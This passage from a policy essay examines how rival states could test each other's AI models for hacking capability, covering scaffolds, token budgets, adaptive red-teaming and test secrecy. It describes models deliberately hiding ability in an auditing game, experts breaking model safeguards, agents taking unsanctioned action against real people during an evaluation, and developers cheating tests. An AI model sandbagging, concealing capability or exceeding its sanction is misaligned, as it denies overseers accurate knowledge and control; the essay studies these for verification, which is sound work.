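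OpenAI had described the cause two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score, but the same two changes also had a large effect on a newer model when ARC Prize ran the test.

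This case bears on section 2's advice that rivals agree on a public scaffold both can inspect. ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness for a similar reason, to compare companies on equal terms through a shared interface. On this test, the model scored 37 points lower with that harness than with the better one. But the better harness depends on stored reasoning that outsiders can't read, and in a test between rivals only the host could supply that reasoning. Puzzle games aren't a dangerous capability, though, and a plain harness might lower scores much less on a different battery.

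A limit on computing can hide capability even when the scaffold stays the same. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from Britain's AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six American models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far larger token budgets than testers normally allow. They also summarised old messages and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The gains varied with the type of task. On FrontierMath, which contains very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9. Both gains differed widely between models, and the mathematics figure rests on only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repairs, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million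 tokens added 0.3 points.

Scores on hacking tasks were among those that hadn't levelled off. AISI had earlier run ten models on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. A model counted as still improving if its score rose by as little as 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, so some of the remaining gain may be small. But the limit was ten times the larger one in section 2's joint exercise, so these ten models did not show the levelling-off that testers saw there.

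McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much feedback on correctness helps. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't. On software repairs, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. A battery that withholds this feedback would understate what a hacker could do, since a hacker can usually see whether an attack worked.

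An attacker with modest resources can find some of these gains without inside help. Wei and colleagues took an open model with 32 billion weights and a published hacking scaffold, which together solved 58% of 36 high-school-level exercises in a single attempt. Using 8 hours on one data-centre chip, costing less than $36, and no outside expertise or stronger model, they improved the agent through retries, longer runs, rewritten prompts, a revised workflow and further training on its own successes. The best result was more than 40% above the baseline, which would put it at about 81% or higher. Letting the model rewrite its prompt after each failure worked better than plain retries, so a battery that counts only retries would miss part of the gain. The improvement was much smaller where a failed attempt changes the target, for example by locking an account, because the attacker then gets only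 one try.

An older example from the same family of exercises, InterCode-CTF, shows how far published scores can lag behind capability. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.0 model solved 29% of the tasks. Another team reached 72% with a specially built scaffold, and Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research reached 95% within weeks using ordinary methods (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024). They used better prompts, a few extra tools and up to five attempts. The differences between these scores overstate the effect of elicitation, since the teams used different models and counted 81, 100 and 85 tasks respectively.

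The Palisade results include a fairer comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with a bare set-up and one attempt, and 79 with the improved set-up, five attempts and no help from other models. Turtayev and colleagues worried that their models had seen some answers in training, so they told an agent to submit answers without doing the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven took only one or two turns, which suggests they were easy to guess. Memorised answers can't explain most of the jump from 26 to 79, because the same model had the same memory both times. These models are now old, and newer ones need less help with tasks this easy.

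Retries alone usually add less than the 5% example suggests. On the same 85 tasks, GPT-4 solved 40 with one attempt and 53 with ten. When CAISI ran five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts at 47% or 25 at 57% would have solved more than 99% of the tasks. In practice, a model solves some tasks on some attempts but fails others every time, and only a better method helps with the latter.

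### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

A state that favours the fixed battery can object that it understates capability less than it used to. In 2024, testers had to tell models to make a plan, give them a place for notes and repair the format of their commands. Newer models do much of this unprompted, so an ordinary public scaffold may already bring out nearly all of their capability.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, cites a 2024 METR finding that on some agent tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between versions of a model. By February 2026, specialised scaffolds seemed to matter less. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default scaffolds, one of which is a very simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, with the coding harnesses that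 Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. Neither company's harness gave its model, Opus 4.5 or GPT-5, a longer time horizon. However, the comparison covers only harnesses that the companies sell, and developers may have better ones for internal use.

Results on software repair show a similar pattern. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming fixes, with little elicitation and 62% with a lot. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, reports that a deliberately minimal scaffold now reaches about 74% on the same set with a leading model. Another team's scaffold, which started out similarly minimal, reached 71.9% after software improved it automatically. Adding long-term memory alone raised that scaffold's score by 5.6 points. The 74%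 and 71.9% scores may come from different models, so they don't prove that extra scaffolding is useless.

Starace tested the objection directly. He registered his predictions in advance, including that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. He then ran five models on GAIA, a set of office and research questions that require searching the web and reading files, with three scaffolds and three attempts per question. One scaffold was the simple loop, another split the work between a planner, a worker and a reviewer, and the third wrote a full plan before it started. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold in percentage points.

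| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (smallest of the three Claude models) | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (most capable of the three) | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds falls steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, which fits the objection. It doesn't fall on the harder questions, where Opus 4.7 scores 56% with its worst scaffold and 84% with its best. GPT-5.5 fits the objection on both sets of questions, so the pattern may depend on the developer as much as on capability.

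The 28-point figure comes from a table that leaves out several hundred runs with Anthropic's models because a software fault spoiled them. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus on the harder questions is 14 points, and the Claude models still show no steady decline there. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain some of its shortfall. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, which could make the scaffold matter more than it would in a serious test.

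The AISI study found a similar split for computing budgets. On capture-the-flag exercises that models could already solve, newer models used fewer tokens, so a fixed budget goes further with each release. But newer models also solved harder exercises and gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving as the budget grew. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that fixed-budget scores may understate capability more as models advance. They used simple methods, so a team that tuned its approach to each test could have found larger gaps.

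So the gap seems to shrink on tasks that models have mastered and to persist on tasks at the edge of their ability, which make up most of a red-line battery. Two states that want the line to bind future models would draw it a little beyond what current models can do, so a model that found the 40 tasks easy would already have crossed it. The evidence from SWE-bench and GAIA's easier questions is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

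Whether the gap has shrunk can also depend on whether it is measured as a ratio or in points. On ARC-AGI-3, the better settings multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 2.9 and GPT-6 Astra's best score by 1.6, but they added 25 points for Sol, the older model, and 37 for Astra. The two results come from different sets of games, and Astra had little room left to improve at 99.9%. The ratio matters for a red line set in hours, while the point difference matters for one set at 20 tasks out of 40.

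None of these studies tested a model whose developer wanted a low score, and there is no obvious reason for a gap that a host creates on purpose to shrink as models improve. The hijacking tests suggest that the gap could grow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the old attacks better than its predecessor did, so anyone relying on those attacks would have concluded that the model was getting safer, but the new attacks still succeeded four times in five.

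## How open-ended adaptive testing works, and what its findings prove

Adaptive testers use each failure to decide what to try next, as CAISI and its British partner did when they found the hijacking attacks in section 3. The result depends on the testers as well as the model. A developer looking for weaknesses can accept that, but two states deciding whether one of them has broken an agreement may not.

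### The loop

A careful team goes through the following steps.

1. Run the model on practice tasks with the current prompts and scaffold, and keep a full record of every attempt.
2. Read the records of the failures and work out what went wrong.
3. Change one thing that might fix it, in the prompt, the scaffold or, if the rules allow, the model's training.
4. Run the tasks again, and keep the change only if the score rises by more than luck would explain.
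5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out or several changes in a row add little.
6. Run the final version on tasks kept aside for the purpose, and report that score.

Step 2 takes the most skill. A model that stops halfway through a break-in may not know the next technique, may have forgotten what it found earlier, or may be hiding what it can do, and the test records can look much alike in all three cases. Testers can often identify the cause only by making a change that would fix one of these problems but not the others.

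An invented log for 100 practice tasks shows how this might go.

| Round | What the testers saw | What they changed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (starting point) | Nothing | 22 |
| 2 | The model searches the same machines twice | Added a running list of machines to the scaffold | 31 |
| 3 | It gives up after one failed route | Told it to plan three routes first | 37 |
| 4 | It spends its budget reading long files | Added a search tool | 38 |
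| 5 | It misreads one common type of server | Trained it on 16 solved examples | 52 |

A team that stopped when a round added fewer than two tasks would have finished at 38. Falling returns show that one kind of change is nearly exhausted, but they are weak evidence about kinds the team has not tried. If the agreement ruled out fine-tuning, round 5 would not happen, and the log would still look complete.

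UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how AISI staff spent two weeks trying to improve an AI agent's performance on a set of hacking tasks reserved for development. They changed the tool through which the agent runs commands, its prompts, and how it organises long tasks. They then compared the new agent with their previous best one on the main task set. Both agents used the same underlying model.

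The report also gives working times for two tests of safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. AISI's experts looked for a single technique that would make a model answer a wide range of forbidden questions about biology. They needed 10 minutes for one leading model, because a publicly known weakness still worked. They needed more than 7 hours for another, released six months later, and had to develop a new technique. They have found such a technique for every system AISI has tested, but a team with a six-hour limit would have reported that the second model's safeguards held.

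These tests measured how hard it is to get past a model's defences. That matters less between rival states, because a host that holds the weights can remove its own safeguards. The results of a search for hidden ability depend just as much on the time spent.

### What a success proves and what a failure proves

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This is one of the closest cases on record to a test agreed between rivals, although they examined the model as a commercial product shortly before its open release, not under such an agreement. One task was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once.

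That single success proves the model can do the task, while the nine failures show only how reliable it is. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it a way in and tells it to attack. They limited the claim because their test network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a path through it. A host could fairly insist on the same limits. It could also ask to see the run repeated, or at least to check the record for the kinds of cheating described in section 2.

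Failing to find a weakness proves much less than finding one. Red-teaming in general can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University that drew on a workshop with people from government, companies and universities. CSET advises reading a result as a snapshot of what happened under particular conditions.

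Even for one fixed method, a run of failures is weak evidence that the method cannot succeed. Suppose a team makes 30 independent attempts at a task and all fail. The standard 95% upper bound on the chance of success per attempt is then 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. An attacker with a 9.5% chance per attempt would have a greater than 99% probability of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. To push the bound below 1%, the team would need about 300 failures in a row, and the bound would still not apply to methods it did not try.

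AISI warns that its results may underestimate what models can do at their best, because it often cannot fine-tune them, uses less computing power than it could, and does not always build a scaffold for the specific model. If the best-staffed government testers say this about models whose developers cooperate, a test that finds no dangerous capability in a rival's model deserves at least as much caution.

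Testers would report a negative verdict more honestly if they included the effort behind it, such as "not reached by six testers in 240 hours with fine-tuning on up to 16 examples". A CSET paper says testers should be able to compare how well different systems were red-teamed. Two states would need a comparison of this kind, because otherwise a cursory test and a thorough one would produce the same certificate.

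### When two teams disagree

Some disagreement between teams comes from luck. If Kimi K3's true chance of finishing the network was 10% per attempt, a second team making ten attempts with the same set-up would have a 35% chance of seeing them all fail. Two such teams would disagree about whether the model can finish the network in about 45% of cases.

Evaluators can also reach different results for the same model because their methods differ. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its overall set of tests in advance, used the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that its installation worked. The gap came mainly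 from which tests each side counted, since the model did worse on several that DeepSeek had not reported, including two that CAISI believes the model had not seen in training. CAISI notes that its scores on one programming test that both used tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of its prompts, scaffold and token budget.

DeepSeek wanted a high score because it was selling the model. In a dispute over a red-line test, the host would instead report the lower score.

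An adaptive test imposes a stricter limit on whichever state faces the better testers, even though both signed the same text. Suppose states A and B have equally capable models, but A has much better testers. A's team gets B's model to complete 22 of the 40 tasks, while B's team gets A's model to complete 15. With the trigger at 20, B must withhold its model, while A may release an equally dangerous one. B would probably notice this before signing and could ask for joint teams or help training its testers, but A would be reluctant to give either.

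### The auditing game

The best evidence on what a skilled team can miss comes from an experiment that AISI ran with FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, and published in December 2025 as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it can. One team prepared models and another examined them, with three or four people on each team.

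The first team delivered five models, two of which hid some of their ability. The team had to prove to a referee that each of these two could score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task than it showed. The three honest models could have odd habits, such as switching languages, so that the examiners could not identify the other two by strange behavior alone. The examiners knew none of this. They had the models' weights, a set of test scores, and a weaker model known to be honest for comparison.

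In the first phase, the examiners had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and look at the models' internal activity, but they could not do any training. They classified one of the five models correctly. They were suspicious of all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two that hid ability. Prompting misled them most, because several prompts, some unrelated to the task, raised the honest models' scores at least as much as those of the models hiding ability. One honest model was a copy of the comparison model, padded to look bigger. The examiners expected more from a model of its apparent size and took its ordinary mistakes as evidence of deceit.

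In the second phase, the examiners had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 correct demonstrations of the test tasks, but they chose to use only one per task. Training on a single demonstration brought Cedar back to full performance, and the examiners identified it. Overall, they got two of five right.

| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
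| Cedar (hid ability on most tasks) | Missed | Caught |
| Oak (hid ability on hacking tasks only) | Caught | Missed |
| Three honest models | All three suspected | One cleared, two still suspected |

Oak's case should worry two states with a red line on hacking. The examiners flagged Oak in the first phase. In the second, they ran out of time before they could train any model on the hacking tasks. They did train Oak on other tasks, saw no gain, and lowered their suspicion. Once the answers were known, the researchers found that one hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. A team with twice the time might well have caught Oak's hacking ability.

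Training also improved honest models. One gained 10 points on hard science questions, and the comparison model gained 10 points on reasoning tasks. The examiners kept whichever stage of training produced the highest test score, which would tend to raise every model's score slightly. Because honest and dishonest models both improved, training was much better at bringing out ability than at proving that it had been hidden. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a shorter account of the game, adds that outside testers often lack the access needed for such training, and that the training may not suit open-ended work where nobody can write a perfect demonstration.

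The results rest on ten models, including five from an easier trial round, and on one team of examiners. Both models that hid their ability in the main game came from the same open model, which was already well behind the frontier. Taylor and colleagues warn that models that hide ability for reasons of their own may resist training better than these did. The rules also barred the first team from training its models against tools that read their internal activity, a limit that a state with months to prepare would not face. I therefore find the success of training encouraging, but I expect rival states testing each other's models to have more trouble than these examiners did.

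### Does fine-tuning reveal a capability or teach it?

A host would naturally reply to a result like Oak's by saying that the tester taught the model something new. In Oak's case that would have been partly true. The model was hiding 13 points on the hacking tasks, and one demonstration raised its score by about 35, so more than half of the gain did not come from hidden ability. A tester who announced that the host had concealed 35 points would have been wrong, and the test itself would not have revealed the error.

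The type of training does not show whether a model gained a new capability or only revealed one it already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that raises the likelihood of behaviour the model could already produce from training that widens the range of what it can produce. Training on examples can do either, since very good examples may pass on behaviour the model would never have reached alone. Training by reward can also do either, and sometimes it only strengthens existing behaviour. A treaty that allowed one technique and banned the other would therefore not separate revealing a capability from creating one.

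Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the training put into the model. When a model gives probability *p* to the correct answer, the answer "costs" −log₂ *p* bits, which is 2 bits at 25% and about 0.15 bits at 90%. The tester feeds in the training examples one at a time, recording each answer's cost before the model trains on it. The measure is then:

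excess description length = (total cost of the *n* training answers) − *n* × (average cost of new answers after training)

Two models might both start at 25% on four-option questions and end at 90% after 100 examples. If the first jumps to 90% after three examples, its excess is 3 × 1.85, or about 5.5 bits. If the second improves steadily throughout, its excess is about 92 bits. Their scores before and after are identical, but the first seems to have needed very little training.

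The measure would help rival states less than this suggests. One example can sometimes convey a whole rule, as Donoway and colleagues show, so a model's success after a few examples does not prove that it already had the ability. A model can also improve quickly at first by learning the answer format. The result depends on the training procedure, so the two states would have to agree on one, and no natural number of bits separates revealing an ability from teaching it. The paper's case rests on proofs and simplified models, and long hacking tasks with many possible routes are much harder to score this way than multiple-choice questions.

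The states may not need to know whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or added it, because what matters is how many resources it takes to reach the ability. An ability that takes an afternoon and 16 examples to add is nearly as dangerous as one already present. Donoway and colleagues make a related point, that people with few resources may be able to use a latent ability, while one that needs teaching faces a higher and more predictable barrier. The limit on fine-tuning that section 1 called for could therefore be a limit on resources, and the states would count whatever score the tester reaches within it.

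### Rules that could settle the dispute

The simplest rule is a limit on training data. The auditing game allowed only 16 demonstrations, to represent the small number that human experts could write by hand. For tasks that take a specialist more than 8 hours, 16 demonstrations would take at least 128 hours of expert work, which a state could pay for. The game's examiners could get demonstrations from a stronger model, but testers of a leading model may have no stronger model to use. The states should also fix the training recipe and the computing budget, since a tester can get more out of the same 16 examples with more runs.

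The demonstrations must come from practice tasks, and the final tasks must differ enough that copying does not work. The game included noughts and crosses against an opponent that always played the same way, and one demonstration took most models to nearly 100% because they could repeat the winning moves. Choosing each network's details at random, as section 2 suggested, would prevent this kind of copying in a hacking test.

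The rule should allow demonstrations of the same kind as the test, including hacking. A host might ask to exclude hacking demonstrations because they teach hacking. But training Oak on other subjects did not change its hacking score, so a host allowed to exclude them could hide that one dangerous ability and pass.

Control models can help test the separate charge that the host cheated. The tester gives the same training to a model that nobody suspects, then subtracts its gain from that of the host's model. If the host's model gains 35 points and the control gains 10, the remaining 25 need explaining. Oak's true concealment was 13 points, so even with a control the tester would have overstated it. A single control is also a weak guide because models respond differently to the same treatment, as the examiners found when they compared prompting gains with those of their reference model. Several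 jointly chosen open models of similar strength would be better, though there may be none close to the frontier.

CSET researchers also suggest comparing a model with its safeguards to the same model without them. This would show how much of a low score came from refusals, provided the host supplied a version that really had no safeguards.

None of these controls is accurate enough to prove that a host was deceitful. Under a sensible agreement, the score would determine whether the model crossed the trigger, and diplomats would handle the question of intent. Otherwise the host could accept the score but escape the consequence by arguing that its model had been honest.

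### The host's objections

A host has good reasons to refuse even a well-designed adaptive test. One is that the testers learn more about the model than its score. To diagnose a failure, they want to see the model's reasoning, which may reveal how the host trained it. The examiners in the auditing game had the full weights, which no state would hand to a rival. Even ordinary transcripts are valuable, because a developer can train its own model on another's output. The budget from section 2's joint exercise, ten attempts at each of 40 tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, could produce up to a billion tokens. With a fixed battery, the host at least knows in advance how much material the testers will receive.

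Another objection is that the test has no natural end. Failing to find a danger never proves that a system is safe, so the tester can always ask for another week, and each week delays a product or a weapon. An agreed limit on hours solves this problem, but the host then knows how much testing it has to outlast and can prepare for it.

When open-ended testing goes wrong, it can also affect people outside the test. AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking evaluation. If this happened while a rival's team was improvising tests on the host's computers, each side would have grounds to blame the other.

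The most serious charge is that testing is a cover for espionage, and the charge has a precedent. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and set up a commission called UNSCOM to check. Governments lent it most of its inspectors. Iraq hid material and moved it ahead of visits, so the inspectors adapted by arriving without notice, using intelligence from member states and, according to the American inspector Scott Ritter, listening to Iraqi radio traffic to learn how the concealment worked.

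Iraq accused the commission of spying for the United States. In January 1999, The New York Times reported that American officials had confirmed that American spies worked undercover on the inspection teams. In March, The Washington Post, citing government employees and documents, reported that technicians who installed the commission's remote cameras had hidden antennas in the relay stations to intercept Iraqi military communications, without the commission's knowledge. The claim that American intelligence used the inspections as cover is therefore well supported. People still dispute how much the commission's leaders knew of the wider effort, and whether the material helped to choose targets when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998. Richard Butler, who led the commission, denied that it had spied for anyone.

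The commission never returned to Iraq after the bombing. The Security Council replaced it a year later with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. The new body's head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but get none back. Inspectors did not enter the country again until November 2002.

Iraq's complaint was justified, but Iraq had also done much of what the inspectors suspected. Until July 1995, it denied having produced biological agents for weapons. It admitted this only after inspectors had traced imports of far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used. A host's charge of spying is therefore weak evidence of whether the host is hiding something. Listening to radio traffic about concealment served the inspection and the hidden antennas served another purpose, but Iraqi officials could hardly have told the two apart from outside.

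A state hosting an AI test would have the same difficulty. A tester might request the model's reasoning to diagnose a failure or to copy a training method, and the log would look the same either way. The comparison with Iraq is imperfect, because the Security Council imposed those inspections on a defeated country, while two AI powers would test each other and either could walk away. The tester would therefore have more reason not to abuse its access, and the host could refuse more easily. A host that agreed anyway would probably insist on inspecting the tester's equipment and watching every probe, which would let it see how its rival runs tests.

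## What a tester gives away by showing its methods

A host can follow most of a test without observers in the room, because whoever runs a model can record every question it receives (section 3). Encrypting the prompts on the way to the host's data centre doesn't prevent this, since the host's computers must decrypt them before the model can answer. Commercial testing has the same weakness. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that an evaluator who tests a model through its owner's API, the online connection that carries text to the model and back, shows the owner every question in plain text.

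Some developers promise certain customers that they will not store the text those customers send to a model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, doubt that this is enough, because they don't know whether developers extend the promise to outside evaluations or whether anyone could check that they keep it. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept its fully private set away from company servers. A state would have even less reason to trust such a promise from a rival.

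The host also has legitimate reasons to see the tester's methods, because it needs to know that the testers are staying within the agreed limits and are not copying the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne call this a mutual privacy problem, which arises when each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret. In the hacking example, the host wants to check the prompts that the tester wants to hide. The tester needs to see the model's reasoning to work out why a run failed, but the host wants to hide it.

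A tester that runs the model on its own computers shows the host nothing. CAISI could do this with DeepSeek V4 Pro because outsiders can install that model. With an unreleased model, the host would have to hand over the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has been given readable weights of a frontier model so that it could keep its test secret. Sealed hardware might one day let the host protect its weights and the tester protect its test (section 7). Without it, a tester that uses the host's computers should assume that the host reads everything.

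### What the host can learn

The table rates each thing a tester shows by how easily the host can read it and what the host could do with it. The ratings are judgements about what a log would contain, because there seem to be no published measurements of how much a developer has learned by watching an outside evaluation.

| What the tester shows | How easily the host reads it | Gain to the host's own capability | Help in passing the next test |
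|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Word for word | Small, and fades with newer models | Some |
| Scaffold design | Mostly, from the text the scaffold sends | Large | Some |
| Fine-tuning recipe and examples | Completely, if the host runs the training | Large | Large |
| Tasks and scoring program | Tasks completely, scoring only if it runs on the host's machines | Moderate | Large |
| Expert questions about weapons | Word for word, usually without answers | Small for its AI, perhaps large for its weapons scientists | Some |
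| Number of attempts and computing budget | Exactly | Small | Large |
| Which dangers worry the tester | By inference from the choice of tasks | None | Large |
| What the tester failed to find | Completely, if the host knows what it hid | None | Large |

Prompts are the easiest to copy, but they go out of date. The instruction to "think step by step" once raised models' scores on many tasks. By the time of the joint exercise in section 2, a similar prompt lowered a newer model's score. A host that copied the tester's prompts would probably get a year or two of use from them.

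The scaffold is worth more. The tester can keep the scaffold's code at home, but the host can read the text it sends to the model, including descriptions of tools, the results of commands and summaries of what the model has done. In section 4's invented log, the host would see the running list of machines appear and the score rise. Its engineers could build a similar list into their own scaffold in an afternoon without seeing any code. The two changes that raised scores so much on ARC-AGI-3 (section 3) can be described in one sentence. The host's engineers would also skip the search, in which the testers may have discarded a dozen ideas before finding one that worked. A good scaffold often works with other models too, so the host could use it on every model it runs.

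Fine-tuning gives away the most, because the host holds the weights and so would normally run the training and see every example and setting. Even the sixteen worked solutions discussed in section 4 represent weeks of expert work. The host could keep training on them after the testers leave, and its own hackers could read them.

The tasks are also useful to the host. Bucknall and colleagues, in the survey of cooperation between rivals that section 2 drew on, warn that a numerical test of a dangerous capability gives a developer a target while building that capability. Tasks that a program can score are even more useful, because a developer can train a model on them directly by rewarding each success. Forty mock networks, with a program that checks for the marked file, could serve as a small training set for hacking. This applies to the fixed battery as well, since the host has all 40 tasks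 from the day it signs. A capable host could write such tasks itself, though, so having the tester's tasks would mainly save it labour.

Questions about biological or chemical weapons might help the host's weapons scientists, though they would help its AI developers very little. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may require such knowledge. Even without its answer, a question can reveal which step the tester's experts consider difficult. Similarly, if a hacking task uses a mock network modeled on the tester's own power grid, the host learns which parts of the grid the tester thinks an intruder could reach.

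### Learning to pass the next test

Some of this information would help the host get its model through the next test without making the model any better at hacking. In the best-known case of cheating on a published test, Volkswagen's cars carried software that recognised an American emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The emission controls worked fully only during the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne think it reasonable to suppose that Volkswagen could not have written such precise software if it had known less about the procedure. An AI developer could cheat more easily, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

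A cheating host can see from a log of 30 attempts per task how much testing its model must outlast, just as it could from the agreed limit on hours in section 4. The choice of tasks also shows what the tester fears. A team that spends most of its hours on one type of industrial control system reveals to the host that its government worries about that system, even if the team rewords the prompts.

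A failed search may help a cheating host most. In section 4's auditing game, the examiners grew less suspicious of Oak after training it on the wrong subjects. A host reading its own logs would have learned that its concealment worked and that these examiners try other subjects first, without the examiners knowing they had given anything away.

A tester burns a method when it loses the advantage of secrecy by using it. The table suggests that a tester loses more by burning a scaffold or a training recipe than by burning a prompt, because the rival can use a scaffold or recipe immediately. It also suggests that a tester can give away something valuable even when it uses only public methods, because the log also shows its budget, priorities and failures.

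### Which kinds of cooperation expose the least

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety. The work may advance AI capabilities in general, or it may improve the rival's capabilities more than one's own. It may also expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

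| Area | Effect on AI capabilities | Secrets and opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Research on verification, meaning ways to check a claim about an AI system | Usually small, if it only confirms claims that both sides already know | Inspectors may learn about hardware, and a rival may plant a backdoor in the checking tool |
| Shared protocols | Minimal, since they mostly write down established knowledge | Little, if they leave out sensitive detail, though states may bend standards to suit themselves |
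| Shared infrastructure, such as computing and software tools | Possibly some, as general tools also speed up other AI work | A rival may misuse the computing or plant a backdoor |
| Joint evaluations | Elicitation techniques can directly improve the rival's models | Sensitive subjects, and privileged access to models and test systems |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" judges protocols and verification less difficult to cooperate on than the other areas it covers, including evaluations, though it doesn't advise states to avoid joint evaluations. The difference comes mainly from how much new knowledge passes between the states. Two states that write a protocol can limit it to what both already know, and a verification tool can confirm a claim without revealing much else. An evaluation is meant to discover something new about a model, often with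 techniques that would work equally well for improving it. These conclusions rest on reasoning and historical examples, because states have little experience of such cooperation.

The classification favours a fixed battery over an adaptive test, because agreeing on a battery is a lot like writing a protocol. An adaptive test is a joint evaluation with the most sensitive part left open. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could lower the risk by evaluating harmless properties, such as a model's tendency to give false or biased answers. Two states with a red line on hacking can't do this, because their agreement is about a dangerous capability.

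### How openness can defeat an agreement

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why states seldom limit their weapons, even though doing so would save both sides a lot of money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors look wherever they want, but that states refuse because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also learn how to attack it.

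In their model, an agreement works only if monitoring is likely enough to detect cheating that the inspected state won't cheat. Monitoring must also reveal little enough that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. Suppose it takes at least a 60% chance of detection to deter cheating. An agreement is possible if the inspected state can safely allow monitoring that gives an 80% chance, but not if it can safely allow only 50%, even though both states would be better off with an agreement.

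Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to his fear for his safety, since the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and inspectors would have seen how his guards protected him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how rival states can limit what inspections reveal. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them on its own soil. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether an outgoing missile was of a banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones. A state that demands unrestricted adaptive testing might first consider whether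 it would accept the same testing of its own systems.

These three cases support the theory, but the two scholars chose them, so the cases don't show how often the trade-off decides the outcome.

In all of them the inspected state bears the risk. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring never reveals anything that helps the inspected state at the inspector's expense. They reason that a state would already have published any information that it gained from revealing. This makes sense when all the secrets belong to the inspected state, but an AI tester brings secrets of its own. Extending the model to cover this takes a third condition, which is not part of their theory. Let *d* be the lowest chance of detection that deters the host from cheating, *h* the highest chance the host can allow without exposing too much about its model, and *t* the highest chance the tester can achieve with the methods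 it is willing to burn. An agreement then needs:

*d* ≤ *h* and *d* ≤ *t*

If *d* is 60%, *h* is 80% and *t* is 45%, the original two conditions hold but the agreement still fails. These numbers are invented, and nobody has estimated *d*, *h* or *t* for an AI test.

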